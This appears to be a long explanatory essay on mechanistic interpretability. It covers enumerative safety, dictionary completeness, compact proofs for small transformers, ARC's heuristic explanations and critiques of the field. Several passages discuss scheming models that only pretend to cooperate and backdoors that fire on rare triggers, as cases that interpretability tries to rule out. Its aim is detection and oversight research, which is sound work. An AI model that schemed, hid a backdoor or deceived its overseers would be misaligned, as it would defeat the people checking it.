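People who worry about AI safety would like to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate anyone. Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on typical data, which can't support such a claim. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to cover everything a model might do instead of only what it did in tests. This strategy, which researchers call enumerative safety, is to describe every part of the network and check that all the parts look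 safe. Olah called his idea vague and highly speculative, and thought it would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

Olah also responded to the worry that there would be too many features to read. Features often form families, such as curve detectors that differ only in their angle, and some language models seem to have neurons for a particular word in a particular language. A large database can be understandable because it has a structure, and Olah hoped the same would be true of networks. If a model had a feature for each of 1,000 words in each of ten languages, a reader could replace 10,000 labels with a list of words, a list of languages and one rule for combining them.

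That would make the list much easier to read, but someone would still have to check that all 10,000 features follow the rule. An exception might matter more for safety than the rest of the family.

It is also hard to know when a list is complete. Researchers often test a dictionary by putting its rebuilt activity back into the model and reporting the "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (*L*_dictionary − *L*_model) / (*L*_removed − *L*_model)

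Here *L*_model is the original model's loss, *L*_dictionary is its loss with the rebuilt activity, and *L*_removed is its loss when researchers delete the activity. If these are 2, 3 and 13, the dictionary recovers 91% of the loss. But a rise from 2 to 3 means the model has become much less capable. The percentage is high because deleting the activity damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

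Lucius Bushnaq, lead researcher on the parameter decomposition at Goodfire, warns in his collected short posts, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that a dictionary might capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. A few common mechanisms can account for most predictions in ordinary text, so a small rise in loss does not show that the dictionary is complete.

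Bushnaq also doubts that a model's features have to form a single dictionary. He imagines a model with 1,000 features for animals, all within a 50-dimensional part of its activity. The 50 dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits use the animals, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attributes, for instance to work out that a furry animal may cause trouble for people with allergies. The same activity *a* is then a sum of animals and also a sum of attributes:

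*a* = Σ (animal strength × animal direction) = Σ (attribute strength × attribute direction)

If a dictionary included both the elephant feature and the 50 attribute features at full strength, it would reconstruct 2*a*, twice the real activity. Halving all the strengths corrects the total but distorts the explanation, because a circuit that simply reads "elephant" would seem to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from the 50 attributes.

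One commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are just combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits respond to particular animals, and that those circuits look messy when described in terms of attributes. He only guesses that such cases are common in real models. If they are, researchers could still list all of a model's features, but they couldn't check the list by testing whether it reconstructs the model's activity. Bushnaq suggests finding the circuits first and working out the features from what each circuit reads, which is close to what he and his colleagues later tried with weights.

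### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, made the case for full understanding in a December 2025 essay, when other researchers, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team, were turning to more modest goals. One of his reasons is that outside behaviour may not distinguish a harmless model from a scheming one, which only pretends to cooperate, because both could give the same answers. Gao compares outside tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger lets the programmer inspect anything inside the running program, and often exposes several false assumptions at once.

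His other reason is that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

Gao admits that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. He proposes two measures:

- **Quality of features.** Researchers explain when each feature is active, predict its activity from the explanation alone, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real activity. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before.
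- **Faithfulness of circuits.** Researchers test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, using a method called causal scrubbing. They replace activity with activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap makes no difference, and check that performance holds up.

The first measure is stricter than the usual label scores because it counts how much a wrong label harms the model's output. The coffee label that Ronge and colleagues examined would predict no activity in a sentence about a coffin, and the model would probably not produce that word. A label that is right about coffee in every test passage could still fail on this measure. The model also runs on the predictions for all its features at once, so small errors can add up.

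According to Gao, every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can think of. He takes this as a reason to start with weaker measures and tighten them. That is sensible, since a test that every method fails can't separate a nearly correct explanation from a useless one. But the zero scores also mean that no method is yet close to the completeness Olah's strategy needs.

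Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers published an explanation of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name. It involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and left out the MLPs. The weight-sparse circuits handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because Gao's team trained its networks to be easy to interpret. He also concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections in those networks are much harder to understand than the ones in the published circuits.

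His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, GPT-2's small predecessor, from which he hopes researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. In comments on the same forum, Gao, who posts as leogao, wrote that an interpretable GPT-3 or GPT-4 would be extremely valuable even if nobody knew how to build another. He also defended working from imperfect guesses. Assuming that few features are active at once gave researchers better units than neurons, and also assuming that features have few connections gave them simpler circuits. Neither assumption is enough to identify a network's true concepts, but Gao thinks each has brought researchers closer.

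### An objection to full understanding

One reader of Gao's essay replied that the goal is either impossible or not very ambitious. The reader considered three possible meanings of "full understanding".

On the strongest reading, understanding a model means that a person could answer any question about it without handing the work to another system. The reader considers this unattainable because AI models absorb more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in their head. This seems right, and the balloon facts support it. But researchers who aim for decomposability gave up on holding the whole model in mind at the start, and people can use a complete description without memorising it, as they do with a database.

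On a weaker reading, the person has plenty of time to look up whatever a particular question requires. The reader thinks this fails too, at least if the answer has to be certain. The person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires all the detail.

This step is too quick, because people can sometimes limit the effect of parts they don't understand. Suppose the explained parts of a model put a harmless answer ahead of a harmful one by 2 points, and someone proves that all the other parts together can change the difference by at most 0.5:

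guaranteed lead = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5

The harmless answer wins whatever the unexplained parts do. If the limit were 3, the proof would not show which answer wins. Finding a limit requires accounting for the whole network, but not understanding all of it. This alternative to full understanding is mostly theoretical for now, since limits of this kind were too loose to be useful even for the small model in *Interactions between crosscoder features*.

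The last reading requires only good approximate arguments, not certainty, and these might still be far more reliable than less ambitious methods. The reader used to be more hopeful about this, but names two practical obstacles. One is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when researchers remove an earlier part. The other is negative heads, which are attention heads that suppress an answer other parts promote.

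Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to an answer, and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the answer loses only 2 points. Someone who measured importance by removal would underestimate the first head's contribution by a third and might never notice the second head.

Researchers can catch some of these effects by removing parts in many combinations, but this makes their explanations larger, as Bushnaq and colleagues found with adversarial removals. Good approximate arguments are possible in small cases, but they may be much longer than the first results suggest.

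The reader also asks why anyone would still call this ambitious. That is partly a question of words, but a researcher who stops when an explanation is useful does differ from one who keeps looking for a test that breaks it. The two sides differ little in practice. The reader likes most of the research Gao describes, expects it to carry over to future systems better than other work, and mainly dislikes appeals to a goal that is probably impossible.

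Gao does not seem to have answered the objection. Elsewhere in the discussion, he replied that the essay gave his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. In the essay, he concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that it is worth attempting because success would be very valuable.

### Claims that something is present and claims that it is absent

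How much the objection matters depends on what someone asks about a model. A researcher can establish that Haiku uses a representation of Texas to name Austin without understanding the rest of Haiku. Replacing that representation with one of California made Haiku answer "Sacramento", and later discoveries elsewhere in the model can't undo that result. Haiku might also use a memorised shortcut, but both can be true. However, to show that Haiku never names a capital without representing the state, a researcher would have to know every way Haiku can reach the answer.

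Claims of presence can be wrong too. Olah gives the example of an image network with a dog-head detector. The layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very accurately, so a researcher who looks for a dog-head detector in that earlier layer will seem to find one. This is a reason to test what a part does, as the researchers did with Texas, but the test can still be limited to a few parts.

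The claim that a model will never lie is a claim that something is absent, so researchers could support it with a list of features only if the list were complete and accurately labeled. They would also have to rule out harmful combinations of individually harmless features.

It is also unclear what researchers should look for. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, Charbel Raphael calls the plan to enumerate every type of feature very poorly specified. A model that understands detective stories needs some representation of lying, so finding a feature for lies wouldn't show that the model lies. Researchers would have to show that the model never uses this feature to deceive the person it is talking to, which is a claim about all the feature's connections in all circumstances. Olah thought people might only need to rule out "deliberate" failures, but said it was very unclear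 how to define those.

Even a complete list might contain features that nobody can label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model uses it and people can't understand it even with help. They distinguish a strong conjecture, that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that has explanatory knowledge, from a weak one, that people can understand most of it. Gauderis and colleagues rely on the weak conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either, leaving that to later work. The weak conjecture would be enough to support many claims that a mechanism is present, but a claim that a harmful mechanism is absent needs something closer to the strong one, because the mechanism could lie in the part that people can't understand.

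Incomplete coverage can still provide some evidence of absence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain harmful mechanism, and researchers would recognise it if they looked at it. If their search covers a share *c* of the places where it might be and finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

0.1 × (1 − *c*) / [0.1 × (1 − *c*) + 0.9]

With 90% coverage, the chance falls from 10% to about 1.1%. That would be a useful result, though far from proof of absence. Ordinary testing can't prove absence either, because nobody can try every prompt.

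The calculation assumes that the harmful mechanism is as likely to be in the covered part as anything else. That is doubtful when a dictionary finds the features, because dictionaries are trained to reconstruct activity on ordinary text. A feature that is active only in rare circumstances contributes little to that goal, so the dictionary can easily miss it. If the search had only a 30% chance of covering such a mechanism, finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists to only about 7.2%. A model that behaves well until a rare trigger appears is one of the cases people most want to rule out.

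Detailed study is still worthwhile. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts responds to the worry that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that complexity does not discourage biologists. The comparison is a good defence of claims that a mechanism is present, since biologists can establish what a heart does without a complete account of the body. But it is much harder to show that a drug has no other effect anywhere in the body, which is why biologists keep discovering unexpected side effects.

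### A car and a 17th-century scholar

Bushnaq thinks it is too early to ask whether a list is complete. In another of his short posts, he writes that he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk in the same way that a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs to know how a combustion engine works, rather than have a description of every plate and cable. Bushnaq ultimately wants a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself, without training a model.

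Lillicrap and Kording had proposed a similar test. They wrote that a useful language for describing networks would let people write code for a powerful image recogniser or Go player without a learning procedure. By this test, a complete list of features would not be enough unless someone could learn from it how to build a network that does the same thing. Researchers have passed the test for very small tasks, such as finding the second-largest number, for which ARC built a network by hand.

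Commenters doubted that GPT-4 has an equivalent of the engine. One suspected that any short sketch of how language models work would be disappointing, and that the illuminating explanation, if there is one, would be tremendously complex. Others suggested starting with TinyStories models, which have only millions of parameters and write simple children's stories. One commenter first dismissed these models as a collection of rules of thumb, then read some of their stories and decided that fully understanding one of the models would be a worthwhile project. A one-layer model tended to lose track of what it had written a paragraph earlier, while a two-layer model told fairly coherent stories. Explaining that difference would be a small part of what Bushnaq is asking for.

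*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the length of a proof about a model's behaviour to measure how far someone has compressed the explanation. A researcher who worked on the paper replied that Bushnaq compares explanations with the wrong thing. In this researcher's view, the longest explanation is a record of every step the network takes on every piece of its training text, not a list of all its parts, and understanding comes from compressing that record.

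The full record is far longer than the list of weights. A model with a billion parameters has a billion weights to list. If its training text has 20 billion tokens, and processing each one takes two billion operations, the full record has about 40 billion billion steps.

A car works the same way. In an hour's drive at 3,000 revolutions per minute, each cylinder of a typical engine draws in air and fuel, compresses the mixture, burns it and pushes out the exhaust 90,000 times. One description of this cycle covers all 90,000 repetitions and would also cover tomorrow's drive. It doesn't shorten a list of the car's parts, but it explains the car's movement far more briefly than a frame-by-frame account would.

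The reverse can also happen: ARC's 432-parameter network has a short list of parts, but nobody has found a short explanation of its behaviour.

The researcher goes further and claims that a frame-by-frame description would eventually convince the scholar that the car can move, provided the scholar already understood how a spark forms and how petrol burns. The scholar would then "just" have to hold the whole explanation in their head at once. For neural networks, the equivalent building blocks are addition and multiplication, which people already understand.

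But that last step is most of the problem. A scholar who had watched every frame would know that this car moved on this occasion, but might still be unable to predict what would happen with an empty tank or to build an engine of a different size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's straightforward explanation provides the same kind of knowledge about a network. A short explanation also has to be one that a person can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

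The idea of compressing behaviour also helps with the facts about balloons. A complete explanation of a language model would have to include the facts the model has learned, so it would be at least as long as a list of them. But the way the model looks them up might be much simpler. If it retrieves a million facts by the same method, one explanation could cover every retrieval.

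## Compact proofs

Someone who knows why a model answers correctly should be able to establish how often it does so without running it on every input. Jason Gross and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers use what they know about a network to prove a lower bound on its performance, then count the operations needed to check the proof. If a new explanation lets them prove the same bound with fewer operations to check, they understand the network better.

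### The theorem and its two extreme proofs

The theorem concerns a model's average score over a range of inputs:

average score ≥ *b*

The score could measure anything with an exact definition. Gross and colleagues used accuracy and treated all inputs as equally likely, so a bound *b* of 0.95 means the model is right on at least 95% of possible inputs.

Each proof consists of a program and an argument. The program takes the model's weights and returns *b*. The argument shows that, for any weights, the program never returns a number above the model's true accuracy. Since the argument is short compared with the list of weights, the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in one run of the program. The proof's tightness is *b* divided by the true accuracy, so a perfectly tight proof has tightness 1.

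At one extreme, the program runs the model on every input and counts the right answers. The bound is perfectly tight, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model. At the other extreme, the program ignores the weights and returns 0. This proof is short, but the bound is vacuous because accuracy can't be below 0%. Gross and colleagues argue that people need to understand how a model works to find proofs that are both short and tight.

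### Finding the largest of four numbers

To test this, Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models differ only in their random starting points. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to run them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

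The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 12, 60, 61, 5, the number 61 gets about 77% of the attention and 60 gets nearly all the rest, so the output favours 61. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, accuracy stayed the same. The last number in the list also weakly affects the output through a direct path that bypasses the head.

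In the cubic proof, these facts let the researchers check far fewer cases. For example, they proved that a model must get the list 7, 50, 20, 31 right if it gets certain simpler lists right. The simpler lists keep 50 as the largest number and 31 as the last, and use at most one of the other two numbers, as in 7, 50, 7, 31 or 20, 20, 50, 31. The program therefore only has to check combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other. There are at most 64³ of these, about 262,000, with a few versions of each. Because order hardly matters, the program can assume the least favourable order instead of trying every order.

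The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that the head gives almost no weight to numbers well below the largest. If the largest number is 50, the program can treat all numbers up to, say, 45 as a single case, in which each disturbs the output as much as the worst of them would. That leaves only combinations of two numbers to check, about 4,000 in all.

The quadratic proofs avoid computing the full table of attention scores, which has an entry for each pair of a last number and a number the head might attend to. The scores depend almost entirely on the size of the attended number, so a list of 64 values nearly reproduces the table.

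| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Quadratic for attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic for attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is a good tradeoff because it greatly reduces computation while lowering the bound by less than five percentage points. Beyond the cubic proof, the bounds fall quickly. The quadratic proofs reduce computation very little in models this small, and their advantage would only appear in larger ones.

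The averaging trick doubles the bound with about the same amount of compute. Two parts of a network may depend on the same number, *y*. Suppose the first part contributes 0 when *y* is small and 10 when *y* is large, and the second contributes 10 when *y* is small and 0 when *y* is large, give or take 1. The total is never below 9. But a program that finds the worst case for each part separately will add 0 and −1 to get a bound of −1, even though the first worst case requires a small *y* and the second a large one. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on *y* can move its average for each *y* into the first part. The first part then contributes 10 in both cases, what remains of the second contributes at worst −1, and the bound is 9.

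The researchers used 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. For each strategy, they counted how many values someone would still have to find by observation. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one for each possible output on each list. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴ and the shortest proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³, so shorter proofs tended to rely on more understanding.

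The quality of the explanation also affected the bounds. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models whose attention scores came closer to the simple pattern, although in the clearest case this accounted for only 41% of the variation. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the models. They also could not do much to shorten the part of the proofs about copying.

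### Why small errors become large ones

A bound of 30% does not mean that the explanation is mostly false. The main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the network stores only the matrices that produce the table of scores when multiplied together, and a really short proof has to avoid that multiplication.

Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its main pattern and bounding what was left over. The leftovers were small and looked like noise, but a proof has to hold for the worst way they could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound on accuracy vacuous.

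Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 1. When the right answer leads by 0.5, a total error of 1 could change the result, but 0.1 could not. Adding up the actual errors would show which case applies, but the short proof was meant to avoid that work.

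Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up. The errors may cancel only because they are unrelated. In that case, a person could know all the structure in a network and still be unable to prove that the rest of the network has none.

### Addition modulo 59

Those models have no MLP, and MLPs are harder to compress because their neurons are nonlinear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that have 512 MLP neurons and add two numbers modulo 59. The count returns to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

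Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles. The MLP receives waves that depend on half the sum, *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, and outputs waves that depend on the whole sum, *k*(*a* + *b*), where *k* is one of a few frequencies. But researchers had confirmed this only by running the MLP on every pair of numbers, which did not show how the neurons double the angle.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds to a wave shifted by its own angle, φ, and sends out a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral, in the same way that adding up narrow rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

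∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The integral runs over the full circle, and each neuron supplies one rectangle. The right-hand side is largest when *c*, a possible answer, is the correct sum, so the network favours that answer.

With this explanation, the researchers could limit the MLP's error without trying any inputs. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of width *w* whose height is correct at its midpoint is off by at most *w*²/2. The same limit applies to all values of *a*, *b* and *c*, so one sum over the neurons covers every case. (The full calculation also allows for rectangles that are off centre and for angles that are not exactly doubled.)

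For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main model, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the signal, and the proved upper limits on it were 48% to 70%. A limit of 100% would be vacuous, so these limits are somewhat informative, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual error. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. The researchers know this but can't calculate how much the errors cancel without a lot of computation. The limits apply only to the MLP's output, not to the accuracy of the whole model.

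Working on the MLP did explain why these networks handle some pairs of numbers well despite a weak signal. The signal at each frequency contains the factor |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to zero for those pairs. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the frequency, which supports the right answer for exactly those pairs.

### Rival explanations of one kind of network

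*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare explanations that different teams had given for similar networks. In its main example, a network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, which make 14,400 pairs.

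Their program receives a network's weights together with an explanation, and returns a guaranteed accuracy. It must never return too high a number, even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. The program works in three steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer leads in that network.
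2. It limits how much the real network's output can differ from the idealised one.
3. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

According to Wu and colleagues, the neurons together make the idealised network treat all pairs alike. A single run therefore gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs.

The researchers tested 100 networks. Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the true accuracy of 100%. The proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. About half the networks had a guarantee close to 100%, and the others had 0%. The researchers found that many of the networks with 0% did not follow the explanation. Leaving these out raised the average guarantee to 91.7%. A rival explanation, in which each neuron treats certain groups of shuffles alike, gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

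The rival explanation is still true, but it leaves out too much about how the neurons combine. Neurons in all 100 networks do treat groups of shuffles alike, as Wu and colleagues' own account implies they should. Wu and colleagues add that translating an explanation into a proof is an informal step, and that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary in translating this one. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against it.

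Experiments that alter a network's activity have the opposite weakness. The rival explanation's proponents had run such experiments, and the results seemed to support it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network that this explanation could not possibly describe, the results again seemed to support it.

### Deriving proofs from crosscoders

In all these studies, people had to devise a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate this. Because a crosscoder's features span all the layers, a general recipe for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model with a crosscoder. The program can take the features as given and check how well they rebuild the model's activity, which takes less computation than finding them again.

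The proof has to limit the gap between the model's real activity and the rebuilt version. If ε is that limit, then for each layer *l*:

ε*ₗ* = *Kₗ* · ε*ₗ*₋₁ + τ*ₗ*

Here τ is the new error that arises at the layer, partly because features interact, and *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any difference in its input. If *K* is 3 and τ is 0.1 at every layer, a limit that starts at 0.1 grows to 0.4, 1.3, 4.0 and 12.1 over four layers. Almost all the growth comes from stretching earlier errors.

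The real error is probably much smaller, because it would have to point in the most sensitive direction at every layer to grow this fast. But the proof must allow for that worst case unless more is known about the model. This is why the researchers obtained useful bounds for single MLP layers but only vacuous ones for the whole model, even though the model is small. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions lowers τ but leaves *K* unchanged, because *K* depends on the model's own weights.

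The recipe is also unfinished. For attention, the researchers have split the scores into terms that depend on a token's position and terms that depend on particular features. Few pairs of features seem to interact strongly in attention, which is promising, but the researchers don't yet have a complete proof. They haven't worked out how to handle the step that rescales activations between layers either.

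### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can prove more if they ask a narrower question. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits in small image-recognition networks and prove that each circuit's output stays close to the full network's under any slight change to the given images. There are infinitely many such changes, so sampling could not establish this. Instead, they give the circuit and the full network the same input and use verification software to bound the difference between the outputs. They find the circuit by removing one part of the full network at a time, restoring it if the software cannot certify the result.

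For networks that read handwritten digits, an ordinary search that tests circuits on samples took 0.3 seconds and found circuits of about 13 neurons, while the certified search took about ten minutes and found circuits of about 16. Only 19% of the circuits from the ordinary search stayed close to the full network throughout the range of changes. Across four image tasks, that share ranged from 9.5% to 46.5%.

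All the certified circuits passed because the search rejects any that fail. More interestingly, they were only slightly larger than ordinary circuits, perhaps because many ordinary circuits lack just a few parts. However, Hadad and colleagues guarantee only that a circuit imitates the network near particular images. The circuit might still be hard to explain, and both it and the network might be wrong.

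### What a short proof tests

A compact proof tests a whole explanation, whereas the usual label scores test one feature at a time. To get a good bound, researchers have to account for how all the parts combine and for everything the parts leave out. But the calculation doesn't use the labels, so swapping the names "coffee" and "coffin" in a crosscoder's dictionary would leave every bound the same. A proof can therefore show that a division into parts is sound without showing that the labels are correct.

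A compact proof also doesn't require anyone to simulate the model. The brute-force proof amounts to passing Lipton's strict test 16.8 million times, once for each list. A compact proof replaces those runs with a different calculation that a computer can check. At one operation per second, a person would need 24 days of comparing numbers to work through the sub-cubic proof. People only have to follow the argument that the program's accuracy figure is never too high.

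A short proof can thus still be unreadable. The proofs for the four-number task reflect human understanding because people designed them around a pattern they had noticed. An equally short program found by automatic search would score just as well, even if it relied on a pattern nobody could describe.

Proofs also need an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a formula for whether a language model's answer is a lie. Even with such a formula, a bound on average performance could miss rare failures. The cubic proof, for example, doesn't guarantee a correct answer on nearly 800,000 lists. If a model misbehaves only after a rare trigger, researchers could prove a bound for inputs that contain the trigger, but only if they knew what it was.

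### Whether compression is understanding

Philosophers of science have proposed many marks of a good explanation besides brevity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect more than a dozen of them and apply them to interpretability. These are some of the main ones:

- **Accuracy:** it fits the data people already have.
- **Precision:** it rules out many possible results.
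- **Fruitfulness:** it predicts new cases.
- **Unification:** it connects facts that seemed separate.
- **Being hard to vary:** small changes make it worse.
- **Lawfulness:** it appeals to general principles.

Simplicity is also on the list, but it has several meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. The running time of a proof differs from all three. The brute-force program, which runs the model on every list and counts the right answers, takes only a few lines to write but is one of the longest proofs to carry out. People usually find an explanation easy because it is short to state, so running time may be a poor guide to what they can understand.

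Still, compact proofs do well on much of the list. They reward accuracy and simplicity directly, and a useful bound generally requires an account of what causes the model's output. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary. Assigning the wrong role to a neuron in one of the card-shuffling networks would make the idealised network differ more from the real one, and the guarantee would probably weaken. By contrast, researchers can keep enlarging a sparse autoencoder's dictionary without much justification.

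Fruitfulness and unification are harder to get from a proof. A proof about lists of four numbers implies nothing about lists of five. But someone who knows that the head attends to the largest number would expect other models to use the same method. Gross and colleagues did apply their technique to 604 more models trained on lists of other lengths, though they had to redo the calculation for each one.

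I think a compact proof is good evidence that an explanation has captured real structure in a model, but much weaker evidence that a person understands the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call compact proofs a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models.

### Replacing proofs with approximate arguments

ARC funded the work on four-number lists but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to the difficulty of proving that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but one tenth is clearly the best guess because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than another.

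A heuristic explanation applies this reasoning to networks. It treats parts as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and it gives a best estimate instead of a guarantee. For the 100 small errors, the estimate would be about 0.1, not 1. ARC made such an estimate for the four-number task by approximating the errors that the cubic proof has to bound. This estimate was much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

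To compare heuristic explanations, ARC adds up two kinds of surprise in bits, the method behind its figure of 40 bits for the ten-parameter network:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight on-off inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the total is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, so the total falls to 1 + 256 · log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits. But one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because either a statement or its opposite is always true.

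In this case the best explanation is also a proof, but it need not be. The 107-bit explanation is better than no explanation, even though it proves nothing. However, new information can overturn a heuristic explanation. The default assumption would miss a backdoor hidden in a model, for example, because the backdoor is a connection nobody has pointed out. ARC's answer is to search for explanations during training, so that they can account for such structure as it forms.

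*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* doubts that this will work for scheming. An explanation has limited room, and scheming may contribute nothing to the performance that training rewards. The search would have to include scheming without also including everything else that doesn't affect performance. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting, answers to most of these questions.

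In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. The underlying conjecture, according to *Low probability estimation*, is that whenever people can estimate something by running a network on random inputs, some method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. ARC's success with wide random networks is an early result of this programme. ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and proposes to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. Sampling is of little use for this because it would take about a billion samples to observe a failure that occurs once in a billion runs.

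According to a third-party summary of *Competing with sampling*, the explanations that such a method uses could be as large and incomprehensible as the model itself, as long as an algorithm can use them. Such an explanation would not have to meet either of Lipton's standards, because no part of it would need to make sense to a person.

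## The objection that millions of explained parts remain illegible as a whole

Someone could label every feature in a large model and still have little idea what the model will do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott raise this kind of objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They think large models have too many interacting parts for a person to understand the whole from explanations of the parts.

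### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott start by classifying large models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that a handful of the same components would lack, so scientists usually study them at a higher level than their components. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

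The description fits neural networks well, but the advice to start from the top rests mostly on analogy. Biologists don't start from subatomic particles, but they learn a great deal from cells and proteins, which are also small parts. The analogy doesn't show whether features are more like particles or more like cells. The essay's direct evidence is that models often keep the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. That is a good reason not to study layers one at a time, but a weaker reason not to study smaller parts that run across several layers.

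Drivers often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many unconscious factors went into the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that we could explain a model's reasoning step by step when we can't explain our own. But researchers can record every neuron in a model and repeat a decision with one of them changed, which drivers can't do with their own brains. In Haiku, for example, researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California.

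The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think an explanation that people can work with should ideally fit in short-term memory. They doubt that anyone could explain such a model in a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which would mean shrinking its description at least a billionfold. If that were possible, they add, the model itself could probably have been far smaller.

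This objection is an argument from plausibility and has no experimental support. It is convincing that a single paragraph can't explain everything a model does, but separate mechanisms can have short explanations even though the network stays just as large. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a circuit with more than 50,000 parameters whose algorithm researchers could describe in a few sentences. The description is short because many of the neurons do the same thing at different angles, but the network still needs weights for every angle.

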